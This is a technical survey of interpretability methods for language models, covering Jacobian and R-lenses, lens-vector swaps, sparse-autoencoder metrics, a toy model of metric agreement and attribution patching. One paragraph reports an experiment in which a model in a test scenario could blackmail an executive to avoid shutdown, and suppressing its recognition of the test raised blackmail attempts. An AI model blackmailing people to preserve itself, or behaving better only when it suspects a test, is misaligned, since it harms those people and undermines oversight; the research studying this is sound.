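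They tested the lenses on six kinds of prompts with a known, unspoken intermediate, including two-step questions, mental arithmetic and rhyming couplets. Of the three lenses, the Jacobian lens ranked the intermediates highest on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations. Its vectors also had larger effects. On the two-step questions, ablating its vector for the intermediate caused about twice the KL divergence of ablating the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. But the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. A lens can't rank both the intermediate "Mars" and the output "red" first at the same layer, so doing well on intermediates can make it worse at predicting the output.

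A lens fitted on only 10 prompts already beat the other two at finding intermediates. An outside researcher whom Anthropic asked to review the work points out that much of the advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions. After processing "Michael Jordan", for example, a model may have retrieved "basketball", which is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear soon after. Variants of the lens that count only the effect on the current position's output did just slightly better than the logit lens.

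### Why are the early layers unreadable?

In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts of the Jacobian lens are mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that corresponds to words, or they contain more than the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open. Other researchers have since built a variant, the R-lens, whose results suggest that the noise comes at least partly from the lens.

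The R-lens averages over prompts in the same way but changes the backward pass, using three rules from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation:

- At each normalization in the residual stream, it treats the scale r(h) as a constant.
- For the Swish function x·σ(x), it treats σ(x) as a constant, which gives the slope σ(x).
- Where an MLP block multiplies two branches, it gives each branch half of its usual derivative.

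The attention blocks keep their ordinary derivatives. In models that route each token to a few of many MLP blocks, known as experts, the R-lens also freezes the routing.

All three rules make sense if the goal is to reproduce values rather than predict changes. The derivative of a product of two branches, ab, turns small changes da and db into b·da + a·db. Substituting the values a and b for da and db gives 2ab, twice the correct result, and halving both terms fixes this. The normalization rule corrects a more serious error. The exact derivative of RMS normalization removes any change along h, so multiplying it by h gives zero. With a constant scale, the same multiplication gives N(h), the correct value. Golden's detached Jacobian, which also froze the normalization scales and gates, reproduced a model's output for the same reason.

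The R-lens therefore suits a readout, which multiplies a matrix by the whole activation. But its matrix is no longer an average derivative, so the inner product of one of its vectors with αv doesn't estimate the first-order effect of adding αv.

The R-lens found more intermediates than the Jacobian lens in every model tested except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. The gain grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the Jacobian lens didn't show it until layer 14. That early reading may reflect only the association between the two words rather than a step towards the answer.

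An ablation test on 30 two-step questions gives better evidence. The researchers removed the lens direction for the intermediate answer from the activations at the prompt's second-to-last token, and sampled eight answers per question before and after. In nearly all models, accuracy dropped much more when they removed the R-lens direction than when they removed the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers. The sample is small, and for some models the researchers could also tune the weight of an always-active expert in the R-lens. Still, if the R-lens direction only looked more meaningful in a readout, removing it wouldn't be expected to have a larger effect.

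### A failed replication on GPT-2

In an informal replication on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million), the logit lens gave the model's own top prediction a better rank than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining layer, the two lenses were practically tied, with ranks of 220 and 221. The replication used 30 text sequences to fit the Jacobian lens and 60 other prompts to test it. Fitting the small model's lens on 150 sequences instead hardly changed the result.

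The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens, and the replication didn't test for unspoken intermediates. But its second test is harder to dismiss. At layer 9 of the small model, the Jacobian lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting each of the next five tokens, by 8 to 9 nats, even though the average includes effects on later positions. In the medium model, the gap mostly widened for tokens further ahead. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the lens may only become useful in larger ones, as the R-lens results suggest for that variant.

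The replication also shows how sensitive the average can be to a few positions. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the average rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. Unusual values near the start of the text evidently dominated the original average, though the logit lens still ranked the correct token far higher even after these positions were removed. Gurnee and colleagues also saw Jacobians with extreme values in their larger models, but using the median instead of the mean made little difference.

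### Swapping two lens coordinates

Lens vectors can also be used to replace one concept with another. Let s be the token for the concept in the prompt and t the one to insert, and let V be the matrix with columns v_s and v_t. Gurnee and colleagues compute the least-squares coefficients of h in these two vectors, exchange them and write the result back:

c = V⁺h,  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ swaps the two entries of c. The coefficients are unique because the two vectors in V aren't parallel, which avoids the ambiguity of dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. But the coefficient of "spider" still depends on which other token's vector is in V.

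Multiplying out the formula gives

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

so the swap is ordinary steering along v_t − v_s, at a strength that the activation itself determines. If c_s is 5 and c_t is 1, the activation moves by 4(v_t − v_s). If the two coefficients are equal, nothing happens.

One test prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Sonnet 4.5 completes with "8". The lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap made the answer that matched the new word the model's top choice in 70% of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

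Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the intermediate swap worked simply because the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6", both swaps should work at the same layers. The gap therefore supports a real intermediate step, but perhaps not in every case, since the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in the invited reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B.

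Another test applied the same swap to prompts that ask different things about the same concept. If China replaces France, the model should give China's capital, language and continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, but in none for number words at normal strength.

The swap formula may partly explain why some swaps fail. When the original concept has a small coefficient, c_s − c_t tends to be small and the activation barely changes. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps worked best for concepts whose lens vector was similar to the activation before the intervention. A failed swap may therefore mean that the intervention was too small or that the model represents the concept along another direction, so it doesn't show that the concept plays no part in the computation.

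### Concepts that need several tokens

Words such as "photosynthesis" have no lens vector because they consist of several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues propose a substitute that connects the averaged Jacobian with difference-in-means directions. For a smooth function g of a Gaussian variable x with mean μ and covariance Σ, a result called Stein's lemma gives

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

Let x be the activation and g(x) the probability that the word w comes next. The second expectation then equals P(w)(μ_w − μ), where μ_w is the mean activation in contexts followed by w. The average gradient is therefore proportional to

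Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

which is a difference in means multiplied by the inverse covariance. So under these assumptions, one can estimate an average causal effect from activations alone, without computing any derivatives. Real activations aren't Gaussian, however, and the next word also depends on activations at other positions.

They built such vectors, which they call templates, for about 12,700 common words, using short passages that end just before the word would appear. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian", and swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changes the answer to "German". On questions with intermediate words of one to four tokens, the templates worked about equally well at every length, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the words got longer. But like the tuned lens, the templates sometimes showed the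 final answer too early, so they can evidently still reflect a correlation with the output rather than an effect on it.

### A small part of the vector has most of the effect

Because there are more tokens than dimensions, a sum of enough lens vectors can reproduce essentially any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each sum to a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative coefficients. They call the set of these sums the J-space. They then split any vector into a J-space component, which is the closest sum they can find, and a remainder.

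They used this split to study which part of a concept's representation determines what the model reports. They computed each concept's vector by taking the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. A sum of up to 16 lens vectors accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

They then told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and to name it in one word. Before the model answered, they swapped its choice for another item that hadn't been among its ten most likely answers. They did this with three kinds of vectors, scaling every change to the same length:

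| Vectors used for the swap | New item reached the top 5 |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% of trials |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders | 5% |

A difference this large shows that variance is a poor guide to an intervention's effect on the answer. The largest part of the concept vector does almost nothing here. It is less surprising that lens vectors work well, since they are defined by their average effect on the model's words.

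Because the experiment scales the changes to equal length, it compares the effects of the two parts per unit of length, not their contributions to the full vector. If the J-space component has 6.5% of the variance, the remainder of the original vector is √(93.5/6.5) ≈ 3.8 times as long as the J-space component. Another of their experiments suggests that length doesn't explain the result, though. They injected a concept while the model read the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

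The remainder could also work indirectly, by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. Clamping the relevant lens coordinates to their values from an unmodified run, at every position and layer, tests for this. With the clamp, the remainder's success rate in the swap experiment fell from 5% to zero, and its effect in the injection experiment fell almost to zero.

For the naming task, this control nearly guarantees its own result. Near the output, J̄ approaches the identity, so the lens vector for "Rugby" is almost the same as the word's unembedding row. Holding that vector's coordinate fixed therefore nearly fixes the word's logit, regardless of how earlier layers computed the concept.

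A version with two-step questions is more informative, because the clamped concept is the intermediate, not the answer. For each intermediate, such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average over all intermediates. The J-space component, now a sum of 25 lens vectors, accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, about the same as for pure lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, but only 6% when they clamped the intermediate's lens coordinates. That is good evidence that much of the remainder's effect passes through those coordinates, but it isn't conclusive, because the clamp covered all the tokens in the J-space component, which for some prompts may have included the answer.

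Longer texts are harder to interpret. In a test scenario where a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the lens vectors of words like "fake" and "simulation". The model then called the scenario a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognizing the test had helped prevent blackmail. The invited reviewer objects that the ablation may only have kept the model from writing those words, which would change the rest of its reasoning. A single-token measurement avoids this problem because no text comes between the intervention and the result.

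### What the average leaves out

Let K be the derivative of the final stream with respect to h in one context, so that J̄ = E[K]. We can write K = J̄ + R, where R is the context's deviation from the average and E[R] = 0. Expanding the product gives

E[KᵀK] = J̄ᵀJ̄ + J̄ᵀE[R] + E[R]ᵀJ̄ + E[RᵀR] = J̄ᵀJ̄ + E[RᵀR]

For a direction v, this means that

E[‖Kv‖²] = ‖J̄v‖² + E[‖Rv‖²]

The left side is the average squared size of the response to v. The averaged Jacobian gives only the first term on the right. Suppose adding v raises the logit of "Paris" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, but the average squared effect is 1. The same identity holds for the derivative of the logits, J, and its mean.

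The missing term can make up most of the total, as it did at layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B in measurements by Lee and colleagues. Shafran and Geva found that the best directions for different contexts are nearly perpendicular, which also points to large variation in early layers. This variation may be another reason why averaged readouts are noisy there.

Experiments with lens vectors show that the effect of a single direction can vary greatly between tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in languages such as Spanish, followed by different tasks, and swapped the language's lens vector for another's at the question. The swap changed the model's answer from "Spanish" to "French" when it was asked which language the passage was in, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model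 still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often for all the tasks, so the presence of a lens coordinate didn't show whether the model was using it.

The sign of the effect can change too. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, which implied France without naming it, and asked the model to name either that country or a different one. They ablated the lens vector for "France". Since the vector raises the logit of "France" on average, ablating it should make that answer less likely. At layers 75–92 it did, for both questions. At layers 38–54, the ablation barely affected the model's ability to name France, but when the task was to name a different country, it made the model about five times as likely to say France by mistake. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses the representation at the earlier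 layers to avoid mentioning the concept.

### Averaging JᵀJ instead

Averaging the squared effects keeps contexts from cancelling one another. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define a layer's causal dimensionality κ as the effective rank of E[JᵀJ]. If λ̄_i are the eigenvalues of this matrix, divided by their sum, then

κ = exp(−Σ_i λ̄_i log λ̄_i)

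Like the participation ratio, κ is an effective number of directions. Every direction with a strong effect in some contexts contributes to it, even if its average effect is zero. However, the matrix doesn't show which tokens a direction promotes, because squaring removes the sign.

The average over contexts can also have a much higher effective rank than the matrix for any single context. If the output in each of 100 contexts is sensitive to only one direction, and these directions are at right angles and equally strong, each context's matrix has rank 1 but the average has rank 100. So a high κ would be compatible with the few dozen sensitive directions that Shafran and Geva found at single activations. The two measures aren't directly comparable, though, because JᵀJ weights all tokens in the vocabulary equally, whereas G = JᵀFJ weights them by their probability. JᵀJ also counts a change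 that raises all logits equally, which doesn't affect the output probabilities.

Sarkar and Deka didn't compute E[JᵀJ], because an exact calculation takes thousands of backward passes per prompt. Instead, they used SAEs of different sizes for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and estimated each feature's effect on the output by multiplying its activation by a gradient. They counted the features whose estimate exceeded a fixed threshold:

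| | 16,384 features in the SAE | 1,048,576 features | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that are active on at least some text | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6× |
| Features above the effect threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35× |

Most of the features that a larger dictionary adds therefore have no sizeable estimated effect. So when researchers measure an intervention in feature coordinates, most of the additional coordinates that change may have little to do with the output.

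The estimate of κ itself is much weaker. Sarkar and Deka fitted a curve that levels off as the SAE grows and took its limit as the estimate, about 1,990, or 86% of the stream's 2,304 dimensions. The fit used only four data points, and its limit is about 40% above the highest count they observed. The 95% bootstrap interval runs from 545 to 5,130, although κ can't exceed 2,304 by definition. They call the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate. More fundamentally, the number of features above a threshold needn't equal an effective rank, because several features can point in nearly the same direction.

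They also report exactly 328 such features in both Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, because they set each model's threshold so that 2% of the 16,384 features would exceed it. They acknowledge this and rely on other comparisons instead. For example, applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller model gave 336 features. This suggests that the effects are distributed similarly in the two models, but it doesn't establish that κ is the same.

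### Using average gain to filter activations

The averaged Jacobian can also be used to decide which part of an activation to keep. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, compute the singular value decomposition

J̄ = UΣVᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the residual stream, and the matching singular value in Σ is its gain, the length of the average response in the final stream to one unit of movement along it. In Gemma-2-2B, they keep the 1,536 directions with the highest gain, which they call live, and discard the other 768, which they call quiet:

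h_live = V_live V_liveᵀ h

They then train SAEs on h_live. Their new SAE applies a learned linear map and a shift to the activation, then scores each feature by its inner product with the result. It keeps the k highest scores and uses the same feature directions for the reconstruction.

On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, probes that could use only a few coordinates did better on h_live than on the original activation h, so removing the quiet directions seems to make the benchmark's concepts easier to pick out. The benefit largely disappeared when the probes used SAE features instead. The new SAE did slightly better on h_live than on h when the probes could use very few features, and no better when they could use more. Results on a second benchmark were more mixed.

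The singular values describe only J̄, so a quiet direction v can still have a large effect in particular contexts if E[‖Rv‖²] is large. Noroozi and colleagues caution that quiet directions may contain information that is meaningful in some contexts. Discarding these directions may be reasonable when the goal is to detect common concepts with few features, but when the goal is to measure an intervention, it could remove the part of the intervention that matters for the prompt being studied.

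## When must the three kinds of metric agree?

The Jacobian, the measured change in the logits and the feature coordinates are guaranteed to agree only under fairly strict conditions, each of which can fail while the others hold. These conditions all follow from a single equation.

### The equation that links them

In matrix form, the split of an intervention into feature changes and dictionary error is αv = DΔa + ε. The columns of D are the feature directions, Δa contains the coordinate changes, and ε is the change in the error (Δe in the SAE equations). The Jacobian carries both parts to the logits:

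Δz ≈ J(DΔa + ε) = Σ_i Δa_i Jd_i + Jε

The three kinds of metric are Δz, J and Δa. The only approximation is that J is constant from h to h + αv. The equation becomes exact for a step of any size if we replace J with its average along the straight line between these two points.

The conditions follow from this:

- The Jacobian estimate matches the measured logits if J barely changes along the path.
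- The direct logit effect matches them too if, in addition, the later layers don't respond to the change.
- The feature coordinates give the same answer if we multiply each by its downstream effect Jd_i and if Jε is negligible.
- All of the measurements must use the same context, the same token position and the same scalar.

### A toy model

Suppose h has three coordinates, and each is its own feature, so D is the identity matrix and ε is zero. One later layer adds 2·max(0, h₃ − 1) to the first coordinate. There is no normalization, and the vocabulary has three tokens:

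z_A = h₁ + 2·max(0, h₃ − 1),  z_B = h₂,  z_C = 0

At h = (1, 1, 0.5), the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. The predicted KL divergence in the table is ½α²vᵀGv.

| Case | Start | Change | Direct effect on A's logit | Jacobian estimate | Measured change | Predicted KL | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1, 0.5) | +0.5 to h₁ | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0305 | 0.0310 |
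| b | (1, 1, 0.5) | +0.25 to h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | (1, 1, 0.5) | +1.5 to h₃ | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0.463 |
| d | (1, 1, 1.2) | +0.5 to h₃ | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| e | (1, 1, 0.5) | +1 to h₁ and h₂ | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.066 | 0.052 |

All the metrics agree in case a. In case b, the third feature rises by 0.25 but the output stays the same, as in the earlier French example.

At this starting point, movement along h₃ has zero length under G. Wang and colleagues note that adding such a direction to a steering vector has no effect to second order. This approximation can fail for larger movements. In case c, moving six times as far along h₃ doubles A's probability, from 0.42 to 0.84.

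### How small is a small step?

In case c, the slope of A's logit along h₃ is 0 for the first third of the path and 2 for the rest. The average slope is therefore 4/3, and multiplying it by the path length of 1.5 gives the measured change of 2. The Jacobian at the start correctly gives a slope of 0, but it contains no information about the bend at h₃ = 1.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, gives an error bound for predictions of the next layer's SAE scores, and the same argument works for logits. If J changes by at most L for each unit of distance from h, the error of the linear estimate is at most

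½ L ‖αv‖²

Halving the step therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. But L depends on the activation and the direction, so no single value of α is small for all of them. In the toy model, adding 0.6 to h₃ gives an exact match if h₃ starts at 1.2, but not if it starts at 0.5.

The softmax adds its own error. In case e, the Jacobian predicts every logit correctly, but the predicted divergence is 26% too high. To tell whether an error comes from the network or the softmax, add the Jacobian's predicted changes to the original logits and apply the exact softmax. In case e, this gives the correct divergence, 0.052. In case c, it still gives zero, so the error must come from the network.

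### A small step doesn't remove the later layers' response

Reducing the strength doesn't bring the direct effect any closer to the total in case d. If we add 0.05 to h₃ instead of 0.5, the direct effect is still zero, while A's logit rises by 0.1.

Real models seem to contain many responses of this kind. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four instruction-tuned models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much 81 later directions, such as the output directions of single neurons, contributed to the verdict.

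For 68 of the 81 directions, the contribution changed reliably with the strength of the intervention. Of these, 52 worked against the original neurons and 16 reinforced them. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contribution at strengths in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The responses levelled off beyond the opposite-answer values. So these directions behave like the later layer in case d, which already has a slope before the intervention, rather than the one in case c, which responds only past a threshold. The 52-to-16 split may not hold for other directions, because Ahmad and colleagues chose ones that promote or suppress words related to truth.

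Direct effects also tend to be larger for late layers, which write more directly towards the output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) studied a model in which the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, barely more than the 29% changed by removing the top 16 from the earlier half.

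The direct effect can still help rank steering vectors. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) multiplied steering directions by the unembedding matrix and compared the result with the measured gain in probability. The correlations were between 0.73 and 0.84 in three models, though a correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) separates an effect into direct and indirect parts. It measures the direct effect by patching a component's output into the stream just before the final normalization, where no later block can respond, then subtracts this from the total to get the indirect effect. In case d, adding 0.5 to h₃ after the later layer has run changes no logits, so the entire effect is indirect.

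### Feature changes need weights

At the start of case a, one unit of h₁ adds 1 to A's logit and one unit of h₃ adds nothing. When h₃ is 1.2, one unit of h₃ adds 2. The weights Jd_i therefore depend on the activation as well as the dictionary. For a linear scalar such as a logit difference uᵀz, feature i has weight uᵀJd_i, and the weighted changes add up.

KL divergence is less convenient. With no dictionary error,

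KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½ ΔaᵀDᵀGDΔa

and the off-diagonal entries of DᵀGD make features interact. Adding 1 to h₁ alone has a predicted divergence of 0.122, and so does adding 1 to h₂ alone. Adding 1 to both has a predicted divergence of 0.066, about a quarter of the sum, because A and B keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Measuring each feature's KL divergence separately and adding the results can therefore greatly overstate the effect of a combined intervention.

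### When can we ignore the dictionary's error?

If the researcher edits feature coefficients and keeps the original error term ε, as in feature clamping, the activation changes by exactly DΔa, so ε doesn't contribute to the change at the edited layer.

For other interventions, and at later layers, the size of Jε matters, not the length of ε. If the toy dictionary had no feature for h₃, the entire change in cases b, c and d would be in ε, and the feature coordinates wouldn't change. The omission would be harmless in case b, but in case d it would hide everything that changed the output.

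TopK dictionaries create a further problem, because a tiny intervention can cause a large jump in the coordinates. Give the toy model a dictionary that keeps only the largest coordinate, start at (1, 0.99, 0.5), and add 0.02 to h₂. The dictionary switches from the first feature to the second:

DΔa = (−1, 1.01, 0),  ε = (1, −0.99, 0),  DΔa + ε = (0, 0.02, 0)

A's logit minus B's falls by 0.02. Predicting this change from the feature changes alone gives a fall of 2.01, even with the correct weights. Making the intervention smaller doesn't fix this as long as the switch still happens, because DΔa and ε stay large and nearly cancel.

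Li found the same cancellation in Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's TopK dictionary selected in 74% to 89% of cases. The decoded change from features that entered or left the selection had a median length 1.25 to 1.72 times that of the whole activation change, and the change in the error cancelled the excess. With a ReLU dictionary, where coefficients pass smoothly through zero, this length ratio was 0.045.

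One of Li's experiments shows what happens if one leaves out ε. He predicted the next layer's coefficients with a standard linear prediction, which kept the originally selected features, and with a second method that used the predicted scores to select the features again. Selecting again cut the median relative error in the coefficients from 0.739 to 0.121 in one pair of Pythia-70M dictionaries. Li then tested both sets of predicted coefficients on a subject-verb agreement task. He inserted each set into the model, kept the old reconstruction error, and compared the resulting change in a logit difference with the true change.

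| Prediction | Mean absolute error in the change of the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Original selection | 0.146 |
| Features selected again | 0.285 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |

The more accurate coordinates predicted the output worse than assuming that nothing had happened. This follows from the equation, because the prediction included a roughly correct jump in DΔa but omitted the ε that should have cancelled it. The result comes from one task in a very small model, so the amount of extra error may differ in other models, but the algebra requires including ε in all of them.

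### The same context, position and scalar

Two measurements on the same prompt can still start from different activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) measures a feature's effect by comparing the model's output from the full reconstruction ĥ with its output from ĥ minus that feature. The dictionary's error cancels in this comparison, but the effect is measured at ĥ instead of h. If a dictionary reconstructed h₃ = 1.2 as 0.9 in the toy model, adding 0.1 to the reconstructed value would not change the logits, while adding 0.1 to the real value raises A's logit by 0.2.

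The metrics can also disagree when changes and slopes are averaged over prompts before being multiplied. Suppose h₃ is 0 on half of all prompts and 1.2 on the other half, and an intervention reduces it by 10%. A's logit falls by 0.24 on the prompts where the feature is active, so the average effect is −0.12. But the average change in h₃ is −0.06 and the average slope is 1, so their product is −0.06. The difference is the covariance between the change in h₃ and the slope. Guo and colleagues found that this covariance was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the ablations they studied.

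They also found a mismatch between token positions. For about a third of the selected feature–task pairs in GPT-2 and two Gemma models, a linear probe on the last token implied that ablating the feature would have little or no effect, while the gradient showed an effect that wasn't negligible. Almost all of these features were never active at the last token, so ablating them changed earlier positions, which the probe didn't read.

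A difference in scalar is the easiest mismatch to overlook, because every number may come from the same two runs. In case e, A's logit rises by 1, its logit minus the three tokens' mean logit rises by 0.33, and its logit minus B's doesn't change. A's probability rises from 0.42 to 0.47, and C's falls from 0.16 to 0.06.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
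| The network bends along the path | Case c | Repeat at half strength. The logit changes should halve, but here A's falls from +2 to +0.5. |
| The softmax bends | Case e | Apply the exact softmax to the Jacobian's predicted logits. |
| Later layers respond | Case d | Add αv just before the final normalization and compare the result with the total change. |
| The feature has no effect at this activation | Case b | Compute Jd_i there. |
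| The dictionary misses part of the change | The TopK switch | Run the model with DΔa alone and compare the result with that of αv. |
| The context, position or starting activation differs | A reconstruction of 0.9 for 1.2 | Recompute both metrics from the same activation, and average only afterwards. |
| The scalars differ | Case e | Save the full Δz and calculate every scalar from it. |

### Agreement doesn't prove the explanation

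All the metrics can agree about an intervention's effect even when the researcher misunderstands how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a linear network that turns an input x into the hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal normally passes through h₃. The value h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

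Now suppose a researcher patches only the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, replacing it with its value from a run with input x′. The hidden values become ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is exactly x′. Because the network is linear, the direct effect, the Jacobian estimate and the measured change are all x′ − x. The patch uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, a route the network never uses by itself, so the result can wrongly suggest that the researcher has found where the network stores its input.

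Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives an object. They trained a direction in the hidden layer of an MLP block so that patching it would switch the model's answer. This patch reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%, while patching the whole hidden layer increased it by 8%.

As a check, they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero. That part can't affect the output, so removing it should make little difference if the direction carries the information. Removing it cut the reduction from 46.7% to 13.5% for the MLP direction, but only from 140.7% to 127.5% for a direction in the residual stream that they also validated in other ways.

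Keeping the intervention short doesn't prevent the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching along one direction never moves an activation further than patching the whole activation would. If the one-direction patch still has a larger effect, that is a reason to suspect a dormant route, but it doesn't prove there is one. For example, patching along the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated reduced the logit difference by more than patching the entire stream did, and the entire-stream patch reduced it by 123.6%.

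## How well does a gradient predict the effect of a full-size intervention?

Measuring the effect of every possible patch takes one model run per patch, and a single prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Researchers therefore estimate patch effects from a gradient, a method called attribution patching. They can check any estimate by running the patch, so the method has produced a lot of evidence on how well a local slope predicts the effect of a large change.

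### One gradient for every patch

Let h be the activation that the patch replaces, which can be the output of a head or a single neuron as well as the residual stream. Let h̃ be the activation from the other prompt and m the metric, such as a logit difference. With δ = h̃ − h, the estimate is

m(h̃) − m(h) ≈ δᵀ∇m(h)

where ∇m(h) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation. If m = uᵀz, this gradient is the backward product Jᵀu, so the estimate is the first-order effect of the patch on the chosen logits.

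In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda demonstrates the method on indirect object identification. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to a store and John hands someone the bag, so the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", and the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". One forward pass on each prompt gives h and h̃ for every activation in the model. One backward pass on the corrupted prompt gives all the gradients, and each patch estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum.

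GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. The gradient method takes about as much compute as four runs, counting a backward pass as roughly two, so it is about 30,000 times faster. Nanda admits this comparison is a little unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

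The estimates were good for small parts of the model, such as the output of one head, and bad for whole residual-stream activations. In GPT-2 small, they were also bad for the output of the first MLP block, but good for the other MLP blocks. A linear approximation works best for small changes, and because of normalization, a change's size matters relative to the rest of the stream. One head usually contributes a small part of the stream, while a residual-stream patch replaces all of it.

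A two-dimensional example shows how the gradient estimate can fail. Suppose the normalization scales every vector to length 1, and a patch replaces h = (3, 0) with h̃ = (0, 3). The normalized activation goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). But the derivative of the normalization at h removes any change along h, so the gradient method predicts a change of (0, 1), which includes the new content but omits the loss of the old. If the metric is the second coordinate minus the first, the estimated effect is 1 and the true effect is 2.

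### Saturated attention

False negatives, components that look unimportant but aren't, matter most in practice. A researcher who runs the actual patch on the most promising components will soon discover a false positive, but will never test a component whose estimate is near zero. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of false negatives.

One source of nonlinearity is the softmax inside attention. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and each earlier one. It then applies a softmax to the dot products of the query with the keys to get the attention weights. If only one key changes, its attention weight is the logistic function σ(x), where x is its dot product with the query plus a constant.

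Suppose x is 6 and a patch lowers it to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the curve is almost flat at x = 6, where its slope is 0.0025, so the gradient method predicts a change of only −0.020. The method is much more accurate for the reverse patch, from −2 to 6. The slope at −2 is 0.105, which gives an estimate of 0.84 for a true change of 0.878. The method's accuracy can therefore depend on which of the two runs supplies the gradient. Nanda's example uses the corrupted run, while Kramár and colleagues use the clean one.

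Activation thresholds, as in case c of the toy model, cause a more extreme form of the same problem, because the slope below the threshold is exactly zero.

Kramár and colleagues correct the attention estimates by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the computation after the softmax. In the example, this gives the exact change in the attention weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

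### Cancelling paths

The other cause is cancellation between routes through the model. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Such near-cancellations are likely because of self-repair and because neighbouring layers tend to have opposing effects.

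GradDrop, the proposed remedy, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's output. It then combines the absolute values of the L estimates:

(1/(L − 1)) Σ_ℓ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

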